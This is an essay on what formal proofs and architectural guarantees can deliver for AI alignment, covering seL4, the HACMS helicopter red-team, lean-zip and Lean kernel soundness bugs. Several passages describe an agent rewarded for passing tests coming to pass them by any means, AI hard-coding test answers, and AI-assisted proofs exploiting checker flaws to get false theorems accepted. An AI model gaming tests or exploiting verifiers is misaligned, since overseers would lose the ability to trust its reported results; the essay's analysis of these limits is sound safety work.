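# What architectural guarantees can and cannot deliver for AI alignment

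## Specifications, proofs and intent: what a guarantee is

AI alignment is the match between what an artificial intelligence system steers towards and what the people it serves or affects intend. Most alignment work relies on training, which sets a system's adjustable numbers (its weights) using data or reward. Training gives no certainty, so engineers test the result and hope the tests resemble real use. By contrast, for some train controllers and operating systems, including the seL4 kernel, engineers have proved mathematically that the program meets a written statement of what it must do. Some AI researchers want something comparable for AI. They look for safety in a system's architecture, which is its fixed structure (its parts, their connections and the kind of computation each part can perform), or in the structure of its representations, the patterns of internal activity by which a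 network encodes something about its input or the world.

The value of such a guarantee would depend on what this kind of proof covers, which software engineers have argued about since the 1960s.

### Proof against a specification

A specification is a written statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough to check the system against. "Sort the list" is too loose, but "the output holds exactly the items of the input, and no item is larger than the one after it" is precise enough. Without the first clause, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification. A specification gap is a difference of this kind between the specification and the intent, which is what the people concerned want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down.

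The advantage of a proof over a test is that it covers every input, including those no tester would have thought of. But a proof applies to a physical thing, such as a processor or a runway, only through a mathematical description of it. Part of that description is the environment model, the proof's formal assumptions about how the hardware behaves, what physics allows, and what users and attackers can do. Applying the proof to the real system also relies on the trusted base, which is everything that must work but that the proof does not cover. This usually includes the compiler that translates the program into machine code and the software that checked the proof. If the compiler has a fault, the theorem remains true but may not apply to the program that is running.

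### Building the proof along with the program

Proving things about a finished program is hard, so the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra proposed developing the program and the argument for its correctness together. The usual approach, as described in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (Dijkstra, 1968), is to take an algorithm and a specification and try to prove that they match. Dijkstra started from the specification alone and derived the algorithm from it.

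His example is small enough to follow. Two processes run side by side at unknown speeds. A producer puts portions of information into a buffer, a consumer takes them out, and the consumer must never take from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduces a variable n, sets it to 0 while the buffer is empty, and changes it by one whenever a portion goes in or out, so that n always equals the number of portions in the buffer. The informal demand becomes a formula that must hold at all times:

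n ≥ 0

Only two actions change n. Adding a portion preserves the rule that n ≥ 0, because n + 1 ≥ 0 whenever n ≥ 0. Removing one is safe if n ≥ 1 but would break the rule if n = 0, so the program has to delay removal until n ≥ 1. Dijkstra then adds a variable called "hungry", which is true when the consumer is ready for its next portion. The consumer should receive a portion as soon as n ≥ 1 and "hungry" are both true. This can happen only when a portion arrives or the consumer becomes ready, so he attaches the check only to those two events. The remaining lines keep the two processes from running the check at the same time.

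Dijkstra noticed that this saves work. A reader of the finished program has to check all of it to make sure that nothing else changes n, whereas its author knows this from having placed every change. He did not think the method was mechanical, since derivation still takes mathematical invention. He and his collaborators built a whole multiprogramming system this way, and he spoke of its "proven flawlessness", a strong claim for anything that runs on hardware. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) has a section on the validity of proofs versus the validity of implementations, a concern now covered by the term "trusted base".

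Engineers now say that a system is correct by construction if they developed it in steps that each preserve agreement with the specification, instead of building it first and testing it afterwards. The B method, which dates from the late 1980s, made this routine in industry. A developer first writes an abstract machine: some variables, an invariant that must always hold, and operations that change the variables. For each operation, someone must prove that if the invariant and the operation's precondition hold before it, the invariant holds after it. This small theorem is called a proof obligation. Dijkstra's step from n ≥ 1 to n − 1 ≥ 0 has the same form.

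The next stage is stepwise refinement, in which the developer replaces the abstract variables with more concrete ones. In the buffer example, the developer might replace the count n with a list of stored portions, a running total w of portions written and a running total r of portions read. The developer also states how the old and new descriptions correspond, in this case by n = w − r. This adds further obligations to prove that each concrete operation does only what the abstract one allowed and preserves the correspondence. After enough such steps, the text contains only constructs that a translator can turn into ordinary code. If every obligation is proved, the last version agrees with the first.

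The first large showcase for B was line 14 of the Paris Metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998. Its safety-critical software took more than 110,000 lines of B models, which were translated into 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety work. Siemens Transportation Systems later adopted B for all its vital software, having found that it cost no more than conventional development. The proofs apply to the B text, so the translator, the Ada compiler and the on-board computers have to be trusted. There is also no higher-level specification to check the first abstract machine against, so someone had to judge that it described a safe railway.

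### What the customer wants and what the machine can do

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, who worked together at AT&T Bell Laboratories, studied that judgement. They started by observing that a customer wants something to be true of the world, and that the machine is only a means of making it true.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The requirement, R, is that entries never exceed payments. The computer controlling the turnstile cannot detect entries. It can only detect when a visitor pushes the barrier or inserts a coin, and lock or unlock the barrier. The domain assumptions, D, are facts about turnstiles that connect these events to R: every entry requires a push first, the next push cannot happen until the previous visitor is through, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given D, the computer can satisfy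 R by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins. That rule is a specification, S. It mentions only events that the computer shares with its surroundings and constrains only those that the computer controls, so a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about zoos.

The three are related by entailment:

D, S ⊢ R

R must follow logically from D and S, with no further knowledge of the world. (*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses E, for environment, instead of D.) A proof's environment model is the part of D that someone has formalized.

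A proof about a program establishes only S. Whether D is true depends on how turnstiles behave, and the zoo's owners have to judge whether R captures the intent. Jackson and Zave show how hard that judgment can be. The real requirement might be about the zoo's profits, in which case the developers might recommend selling the land. The other requirement in their example, that visitors who have paid can go in, cannot be satisfied as written, because a police cordon could stop them too. The customer means that the machine will not stop them.

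Dijkstra argued in 1989 that a formal specification could and should separate software from the world it serves, so that whether the software is correct could be treated separately from whether people would like to have the machine. Jackson replied in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that the software and the world are inseparable. Developers of a radiotherapy system, for instance, have to consider how staff position the patients and what the oncologist prescribes. Dijkstra's separation seems sound as a division of labour, and no proof of S is possible without it. But it leaves all the work on D and R still to do, and Jackson points to a whole class of accidents in which the software satisfied its specification and the result was still a disaster.

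### The landing of Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board flew from Frankfurt to Warsaw and landed in heavy rain, while a weather front crossed the airport. An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, with thrust reversers on the engines, and with ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy their lift. Reversers and spoilers are useful on a runway and dangerous in the air. The aircraft's automatic systems therefore kept them locked until certain signals indicated a landing, and the pilots could not override the lock. The conditions were as follows:

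- Ground spoilers: the shock absorbers of both main landing gears compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels of both main gears turning faster than 72 knots.
- Thrust reversers: the shock absorbers of both main landing gears compressed.
- Wheel brakes, in their primary mode: the wheels of both main gears turning at more than 80% of a computed reference speed.

(An account from the University of Bielefeld has the wheel-speed alternative slightly differently, as one main wheel on the ground and turning at 72 knots, and applies it to the reversers as well.)

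Because of a windshear warning, the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal for that weight. A tailwind they had not accounted for raised the ground speed to 170 knots at first contact. They also banked right against the crosswind, so the right main gear touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, while the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The braking systems then worked, with the spoilers fully out two seconds after the left gear's contact and the reversers at full power after five. The wheel brakes, which could not act until the wheels had spun up on the flooded runway, took effect about thirteen seconds after first contact, a figure Höhl and Ladkin (1997) also give. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, struck an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire.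 One of the pilots and one passenger died.

For the reversers, R was roughly that reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is on the runway and at no other time. S was the condition on the shock absorbers. D, the assumption that connects them, was that an aircraft is on the runway if and only if both main gears carry at least 6,300 kg. R follows from D and S, but D was false for nine seconds. A proof that the braking software met S would have been valid even though the aircraft hit the embankment.

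University courses teach the accident in this form, often with a simpler specification. In *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*, Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) make reverse thrust depend on pulses from a wheel sensor. They assume that the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is false when a wheel slides on water. The real reversers depended on the shock absorbers, but the fault was also in an assumption about the physical world.

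How much of the blame belongs to the specification is debatable. Officially, the cause was the crew's decisions, since they could still have broken off the landing, and the design of the braking systems only affected what they were able to do. Höhl and Ladkin analysed the official report and found that its conclusions omit some fundamental causal factors mentioned in its own text. Ladkin had suggested earlier that the requirements specification may have been at fault. The designers also faced a trade-off, because a looser test for "on the ground" would have helped at Warsaw but made it easier for the reversers to open in flight. A slower approach in better weather would have left the false assumption undiscovered.

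### Events and meanings

The Warsaw logic had to determine whether an aircraft with one wheel rolling and the wings still lifting was on the ground, and ordinary language does not settle that. Jackson advises giving every basic term a rule by which people can recognise the thing in the world, and building only on terms that have a reliable rule. Many familiar words fail this test. He asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight, and whether two planes can fly one shuttle flight at the same time. His most serious example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light depended on the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve.

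A specification in Jackson's sense avoids the trouble by staying at the machine's boundary. It must reduce to rules of two forms: whenever condition c is true, cause event e within time t; or whenever c is true, do not permit e. The machine must control e, and c may depend only on the history of events that the machine shares with its surroundings.

"This file is never sent out" fits the second shape. An engineer can list the channels by which data leave the computer and block the file on each, and a complete log would show whether the rule held yesterday. "The user is not misled" fits neither shape. Whether someone is misled depends on what that person comes to believe and how the belief compares with the facts, so the same sentence on a screen can mislead one reader and inform another. An engineer could substitute an event property, such as "every factual claim carries a link to a source",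 but a link can lead to a bad source, or to a good one that the reader misunderstands. The substitute then has the same weakness as the Three Mile Island light, which correctly showed whether the valve's solenoid had current but not whether the valve was closed.

The line between events and meanings is not perfectly sharp. A property about "this file" concerns events as long as "this file" means a particular string of bytes. If the intent is to keep outsiders from learning what the file contains, sending them a summary in new words defeats the intent without violating the property. Event properties can also be hard to prove, and no general method decides them for every possible program. But they can be stated formally enough to be the subject of a proof, while we don't yet have a formula for "the user is not misled".

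### Architecture, training and goals

The code programmers wrote is usually enough to explain how conventional software behaves. A learned system's behaviour has several sources, and a guarantee about one may not cover the others.

A neural network is in effect a formula with a great many adjustable weights. Engineers choose its architecture, and training then picks the weights. Write f_w(x) for the output on input x when the weights are w. An architectural guarantee is a property P that holds because of the architecture, whatever values training gives to the weights:

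for all w and all x: P(x, f_w(x))

Many networks that classify images, for example, end with a step that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so no amount of training can make them output a 7. Whether an output of 0.9 for an X-ray means that nine in ten such patients have a tumour depends on the network's weights, and therefore on its training data. Engineers can sometimes prove a property of one trained network with its weights frozen. Such a proof may be very useful, but it applies only to those weights, and further training can undo the property.

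In alignment, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not its designers chose it. Goals mostly arise indirectly from training, which reinforces behaviour on examples that more than one goal may fit. Suppose developers reward a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. With the same architecture and training data, the agent may come to steer towards working code or towards passing tests by any means available, and its behaviour looks the same either way as long as the tests are good.

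An architectural guarantee can still be useful here. A rule about events, such as a block on certain network connections, limits what the agent can do under either goal. This makes the agent safer in that respect, but not better aligned.

To assess a claim that an AI system is safe by design, we need to know which property the design guarantees, against which specification, and under which assumptions in the environment model and the trusted base. We also need to know what is left for training, goals and human judgement to settle.

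For an assistant that runs on a computer with no outgoing connection, the property is that a confidential file does not leave the machine. The specification is a rule about network traffic, and it covers USB ports only if its writers thought to include them. The guarantee assumes that the hardware contains no overlooked radio and that the user does not copy the file's contents into a phone. It does not cover anything the assistant tells its user, including any reasons it gives for copying the file into a phone.

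## The seL4 kernel and the unmanned helicopter

On most computers, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, enforces rules such as "this file never leaves the machine." It decides which program runs next and which parts of memory each program can touch. It runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can undo the protections of every program on the machine. Such mistakes are likely. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and that a common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines.

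seL4 is a microkernel. Its designers moved file systems, networking and device drivers out of the kernel into ordinary programs without special privileges. In 2009 what remained was 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that they had proved the C code correct against a full specification of the kernel's behaviour, which to their knowledge nobody had done before for a complete general-purpose kernel.

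Programs on seL4 use capabilities to access objects such as blocks of memory and message channels. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that combines a reference to one object with rights to use it in certain ways. A program without a capability for an object cannot refer to it, let alone change it.

### From the specification to the machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the same kernel: an abstract specification, an executable design, the C code and the machine code. They differ, for example, in how they describe the scheduler, which picks the next thread (strand of a program) to run.

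The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. Its scheduler picks any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. The developers wrote the executable design in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into the language of Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks the proofs. In this design, the scheduler searches a set of queues from highest priority to lowest and takes the first thread that is ready. The developers wrote the C version by hand to make it fast, and it does the same with pointers and tightly packed data.

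The team linked these descriptions by refinement, as in the B method. It defined a relation R between abstract states a and concrete states c, and showed for every possible step of the concrete kernel:

if R(a, c) and c → c′, then there is some a′ with a → a′ and R(a′, c′)

Every concrete step thus matches a permitted abstract step, and the two descriptions still correspond afterwards. So if they correspond at the start, they correspond for as long as the kernel runs. The equation n = w − r in the buffer example was a simple example of such a correspondence.

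Refinement between the specification and the design shows that the algorithms are right, so the search through the queues never returns a thread that the specification would have refused. Most of the difficulty was in this step. Klein and colleagues had to prove over 150 invariants across the levels, for example that if a capability for replying to a thread exists, that thread is waiting for a reply. Refinement between the design and the C code shows that the programmers implemented the design faithfully. Student projects and a port to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and the proof uncovered 144 more. In one of them, the interrupt controller signalled "no interrupt" with 0xFF, but the code tested for zero.

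The 2009 proof covered the C code but assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. The team later added an automatic tool that compares the compiled machine code with the C and proves that they behave alike. On processors where this tool works, the proof no longer depends on that assumption.

Verifying seL4 took far more work than building it, even though a microkernel is close to the best case for verification. The kernel took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype. The 200,000-line proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and libraries. The team expected a second kernel of the same sort to need only six person-years of proof. One later feature that changed less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify. Heiser adds that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten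 times as long would need about a hundred times the work.

### Attacks that nobody listed

Defenders usually work from a list of known attacks, and attackers look for one missing from it. Functional correctness means that the code does exactly what the specification says, so establishing it does not require a list of attacks.

In a buffer overflow, an attacker sends a message too long for the memory set aside for it, the surplus overwrites adjacent memory, and the processor may end up executing the attacker's instructions. The seL4 specification does not need to mention overflows for the proof to exclude this attack on the kernel. If some input let an attacker run arbitrary instructions inside the kernel, the attacker could use them to start a thread that was not ready to run, which the specification forbids. The proof shows that the kernel follows its specification on every input, so no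 such input exists. The same reasoning excludes attacks invented after 2009, as long as they work by making the kernel depart from its specification. It does not exclude attacks on something the model leaves out, such as Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly accesses some memory cells and can thereby flip bits in cells it never wrote to.

A kernel could also correctly implement a bad specification, such as one that lets any program read any other program's memory. The seL4 team therefore proved theorems about the specification too, which *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains in plain terms. Integrity means that a program can change only the data that the system's access policy allows, whatever calls it makes to the kernel. Authority confinement means that no program gains more rights than the policy gives it. Both properties concern what can happen in a single run. They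 therefore also hold for the C code, because refinement ensures that the specification allows every run of the code.

Confidentiality, which means that no program learns anything about another without permission, is harder to prove. The property compares two runs that differ only in the secret and requires that an observer see the same thing in both. Refinement does not automatically preserve this. The abstract scheduler may pick any ready thread, so a kernel that picked threads according to one bit of a secret key would still refine it, but would leak the bit. The confidentiality proof therefore relies on a special scheduler for separate domains, and holds only between those domains, not between every pair of threads. The proof took 3.5 person-years and was completed in November 2012. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, announced the same result for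 64-bit Arm processors.

### Any program whatever

The proof needs some model of the programs that run on the kernel, and the team chose the weakest one available. At each step, a user program may change anything within its reach in any way at all. Klein and colleagues note that this includes benign, buggy and malicious programs alike. Integrity can then take the form used earlier for architectural guarantees:

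for all programs p in partition A, and all data d that A has no right to write: running p leaves d unchanged

This formula doesn't depend on what p is for, so p could be a video player, a virus or a trained neural network, and we can rely on the theorem without knowing which goals the network has learned. That makes seL4 the model for any guarantee meant to hold regardless of a component's goals. The theorem also doesn't weaken as the confined program becomes more capable, but a more capable program would be better at finding where the theorem's assumptions are false.

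### The helicopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used seL4 on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of them was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. It has a flight computer, which controls the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. DARPA first hired professional attackers, known as a red team, to break into the original version. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team succeeded within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. The attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

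Boeing's engineers did most of the rebuilding. They first put all the mission software, including Linux, in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which by itself made nothing safer. They then split the software into partitions with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the parts that handle communication, encryption and mission management in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own partition, and the engineers expected it to have vulnerabilities. The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a correctness proof. The team accepted this because the outside world could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer.

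The red team then got six weeks with the new version, its source code and its design documents. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who ran the programme, write in *The HACMS program* that the team also received administrator access to the Linux partition, to simulate a successful attack there. The team could do what it liked to the camera software, but it could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with people aboard while hostile camera software and an infected USB device attacked the mission computer. DARPA's *HACMS* case study says that the two test pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

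Six weeks of failed attacks are impressive, but they don't prove that the helicopter was secure. In its final report, the red team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and recorded no isolation failures in the verified components. Nobody proved a theorem about the whole helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that the link between the kernel's theorems and the aircraft's security analysis remained informal, and that the tool that assembled the final software was mostly unverified. The programme also left out physical attacks and could not prevent radio jamming. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They considered it a mistake to decide in advance what the legitimate user of a military vehicle might want.

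### What the proof takes for granted

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. At present they are:

- Assembly code: about 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- Hardware: the processor behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Hardware management: the code that looks after the caches and the address-translation buffer is correct and has no other effect on the kernel.
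- Boot code: about 1,200 lines bring the kernel into the state from which the proof starts.
- Virtual memory: memory behaves normally while the kernel itself is using it. The team proved the conditions it thinks are needed for this, but the proof checker cannot tell whether the list of conditions is complete.
- Direct memory access (DMA): no device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel by writing to memory on its own. Drivers for such devices need verification as well, or special hardware has to restrict what the devices can reach.
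- Side channels: the model includes every route by which information can travel. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption, and the project says outright that it is false.

The team also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. These assumptions are much safer. The proofs cover particular configurations, which so far all use a single processor core.

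The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code since 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code and assumptions about hardware and compilers. The July 2026 release fixed a possible kernel crash during cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors (seL4, 2026). These defects fell within the proof's stated assumptions, which is good evidence for the proof and a good reason to read the list of assumptions.

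### Leaks through time

When two partitions take turns on one processor, information can leak between them through its cache, a small store of recently used data, even if the kernel copies nothing across the boundary. Suppose a program in one partition holds a secret key, and the parts of the cache it uses depend on that key. When the other partition's turn comes, a spy program there times reads of its own data. It can infer from the slow reads which parts of the cache the first program used, and so learn something about the key.

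The confidentiality theorem does not exclude this, because its model does not include timing. Formal descriptions of processors specify what each instruction does to registers and memory, but omit by design how long it takes, since this varies from chip to chip. The proof shows that the spy observes the same things in two runs, but those observations do not include how long anything took.

Researchers have therefore had to measure these leaks. David Cock and colleagues did so on seL4 in 2014 and found that defences which had worked well on older processors worked less well on newer ones. In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems provide "time protection" by dividing the shared caches between partitions and resetting the processor's other internal state at each switch. They built this into a version of seL4, but how well it works depends on whether the processor lets software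 reset all the state that could leak information. As of 2026, Heiser describes the work as still in progress.

### The fine print

*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) describes a leak that was easier to overlook than one through a cache, which at least appears in the processor's manual. Toby Murray had worked on the confidentiality proof, and he and his co-authors warned in their paper that it would miss any processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month, a colleague, Anna Lyons, found an example. Arm processors keep a small record for coordinating access to shared memory. The kernel did not clear this record when switching threads, so two threads could have used it to signal to each other. The leak occurred on the processor type for which the team had verified seL4. The theorem was still true of the model, which did not include the record.

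Murray and van Oorschot conclude that no theorem can establish on its own that a system is secure, because a proof is a deduction about a model and "this system is secure" is an empirical claim about the world. They compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which the customer discovers after the disaster. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to lecture on it. Meanwhile, thousands of web pages mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable".

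The two authors also object that proofs have side effects. The confidentiality theorem requires the kernel's delivery of device interrupts to be switched off, so drivers must repeatedly check their devices for events. No theorem covers the more convenient setup with interrupts on, even for someone who cares only about memory and would accept leaks through interrupts. The scheduler that made the proof possible may even open new timing channels. Nobody can say how much a proof is still worth when one of its many assumptions fails.

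The seL4 team holds that stating the assumptions is the whole point. Gerwin Klein wrote in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation" and leaves much less for people to check. He considered it "definitely a big deal", though no silver bullet. Heiser and Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, accept that a specification gap can remain.

The two sides, both of which include Murray, agree on the logic. They disagree about what happens when the result reaches people who will not read the list of assumptions. For seL4, the team seems to have the stronger case, because the list is short and the defect record supports their view. But in its case study, DARPA says that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition and does not mention the assumptions, which is the kind of omission Murray and van Oorschot worry about.

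### Permission misused

The camera partition could still send data to the mission manager, by design. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that the worst an attacker in that partition could do was send incorrect data, and that the mission manager checked what it received. Such a check catches only the errors its designers anticipated. If the camera software sent a plausible report of a flat field where there was a lake, the helicopter could descend into the water without violating any seL4 theorem.

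Further rules can limit the damage. HACMS added a monitor that overrides the other software if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area, and Fisher and colleagues report that the monitor's code was proved correct too. The monitor would keep the helicopter away from a lake outside the area, but not from one inside it. An AI agent in a seL4 partition would likewise be free to act within its permissions. If its owner lets it send email, the kernel can stop it from tampering with the mail program but can't affect what it writes.

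## Software that was proved correct and still failed

The seL4 proof took specialists about 20 person-years. AI agents can now produce smaller proofs of the same kind with very little human help. An early example is lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files. Its code and proofs are both in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it.

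*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes the conversion of zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, do the conversion. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it.

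### What the round-trip theorem allows

The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. For every compression level ℓ and all data d smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

The size limit is arbitrary. Claude needed some bound on the number of steps to finish the proof and chose one that was large enough. A later version on the Lean website replaces it with a maximum output size that the caller sets.

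De Moura contrasts proofs with tests, which an AI can pass by hard-coding the expected answers. "A proof cannot be gamed," he writes. But a theorem can still leave a specification gap. Suppose a "compressor" returns its input unchanged, and so does the matching "decompressor":

compress(d, ℓ) = d and decompress(x) = x, so decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = d

This pair satisfies the round-trip theorem for files of every size, and the proof is one line long, but a 10-megabyte file is still 10 megabytes after the compression function runs.

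Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would not fix the specification, because no program can shorten every file and still recover each one exactly. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share a compressed form, and the decompressor could not return both. A realistic requirement would have to state which files should shrink and by how much, which depends on the files people actually have.

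Lean-zip also has round-trip theorems for gzip and for DEFLATE, the compression method inside both gzip and zlib. The do-nothing pair, which only copies its input, satisfies those as well. A theorem has to connect the program to the published format to exclude that pair. For example, "hello" is not a valid zlib file, because the first two bytes of a zlib file, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31, and "he" gives 26,725, which is not. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, Kiran Gopinathan, who tested the library, lists further proofs about DEFLATE, Huffman coding (which gives frequent symbols shorter codes) and a checksum. The do-nothing pair would not satisfy theorems about how DEFLATE encodes data.

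Even valid DEFLATE need not be compressed. The format has a mode that stores data as it is, and a compressor that always used this mode would produce valid files slightly larger than the originals. None of the theorems that de Moura and Gopinathan describe requires a compressed file to be smaller than the original. Only a theorem about the encoding used at each compression level would rule out such a compressor. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a guide for AI agents working on DEFLATE proofs, has lemmas of this type, which state that level 0 stores the data and level 1 uses a fixed Huffman code.

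Language models can now prove stronger theorems quickly and for little money, and when they do, the harder job is thinking of the properties to prove. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) presents a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Language models proved four properties of its decoding table, including that for each symbol and each target state, exactly one of the symbol's table entries leads to that state. The models needed about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to prove.

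### A hundred million attempts to break it

In April 2026 Gopinathan tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, then gave the code to a Claude agent without mentioning the proofs, since the agent might otherwise have given up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of lean-zip, with tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib.

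After 105,823,818 executions, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. Still unaware of the proofs, it called the library "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The archive parser, which reads ZIP files, trusted the size that a file declares for its contents. A 156-byte file claiming to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the claim first.
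- The Lean runtime, C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for tasks such as reserving memory, miscalculated when a program asked for an absurdly large amount. It reserved too little and then wrote past the end. Every version of Lean up to then had this fault.

Nobody had proved anything about the archive parser. Gopinathan nevertheless counts archive handling as verified code when describing the set-up, which is an easy mistake to make because the library is known for being verified.

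Some programmers objected to the title of Gopinathan's post. They thought the test vindicated verification, since the proofs held and both bugs lay outside them. Gopinathan largely agrees, and considers it the more remarkable finding that no bugs turned up in the verified code. The remaining dispute is over what counts as the program. A programmer may mean the source code covered by the theorems, but a user also runs the parser and the runtime, and loses work if any of it crashes.

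Both sides may give the theorems too much credit for the absence of memory errors. Lean's type system rules out most of these errors in any ordinary Lean program, even one without a round-trip proof. The fuzzing result is therefore good evidence for writing a decompressor in Lean, but weaker evidence for the value of this theorem.

Gopinathan compares the result to a 2011 study of C compilers. Xuejun Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and used it to find more than 325 unknown compiler bugs. One of the compilers they tested was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. They found errors in its unverified parts, but none in the verified optimisation passes after about six years of processor time.

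Failures at the boundary between verified and unverified code can do more damage than a crash. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (Symbolic Software, 2026), a cryptography firm describes faults in libcrux, another company's partly verified encryption library. On processors without certain built-in instructions, the library used an unverified substitute that passed the wrong arguments, so the same seed produced different keys and signatures on different machines. In another case, the verified decryption code correctly returned an error for a corrupted message, but the unverified code around it responded by crashing the program. The firm calls this "verification theater", which is harsh, but a wrong signature is unusable even if verified code computed most of it.

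### False proofs that the checker accepted

A Lean proof also depends on the kernel being correct. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (the newsletter Computer Things, October 2025) mentioned faulty proof checkers only for completeness, because they were so much rarer than other causes of failure. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, May 2026) went further, stating that since the kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness", meaning that an AI cannot get a false theorem accepted.

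On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. But the proof was invalid. It exploited a missing check in the kernel that allowed a contradiction to be accepted. Everything follows from a contradiction, so anyone could have used the same flaw to "prove" the conjecture true, or any compressor correct.

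Gopinathan traced the problem to the kernel on 28 July and reported it. The Lean team had a fix ready one hour later, according to its own account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day.

The second checker accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug. Its developer had fixed that bug a week earlier, but the proof was checked with an older copy. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's flaw because its code for handling these definitions was ported from the official code. The Lean team argues that a second checker still helps, since fooling both took two separate bugs. That argument is good for accidental errors but weaker against an AI that can search for two bugs that work together.

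Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the flaw, because an earlier stage catches the faulty definition. Someone had to send a specially constructed definition directly to the kernel, so the bug gives no reason to doubt proofs by honest authors. The danger is in proofs from strangers, which *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) compares to tampering with a software supply chain, since a project that imports someone else's Lean code could inherit a false theorem. The paper also quotes de Moura's comment on the bug: "This is going to keep happening."

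Patrick Hulin had already used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find another kernel bug, which Lean fixed on 22 July, and Lean's 10 August release fixed several others. On 21 August Lean fixed three more bugs that allowed a false proof, all found by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with the company's internal models. Nanoda had also missed one of them. Another was in the runtime, where memory corruption could lead the kernel to accept a contradiction, so runtime bugs and kernel bugs are less distinct than Gopinathan's critics assumed.

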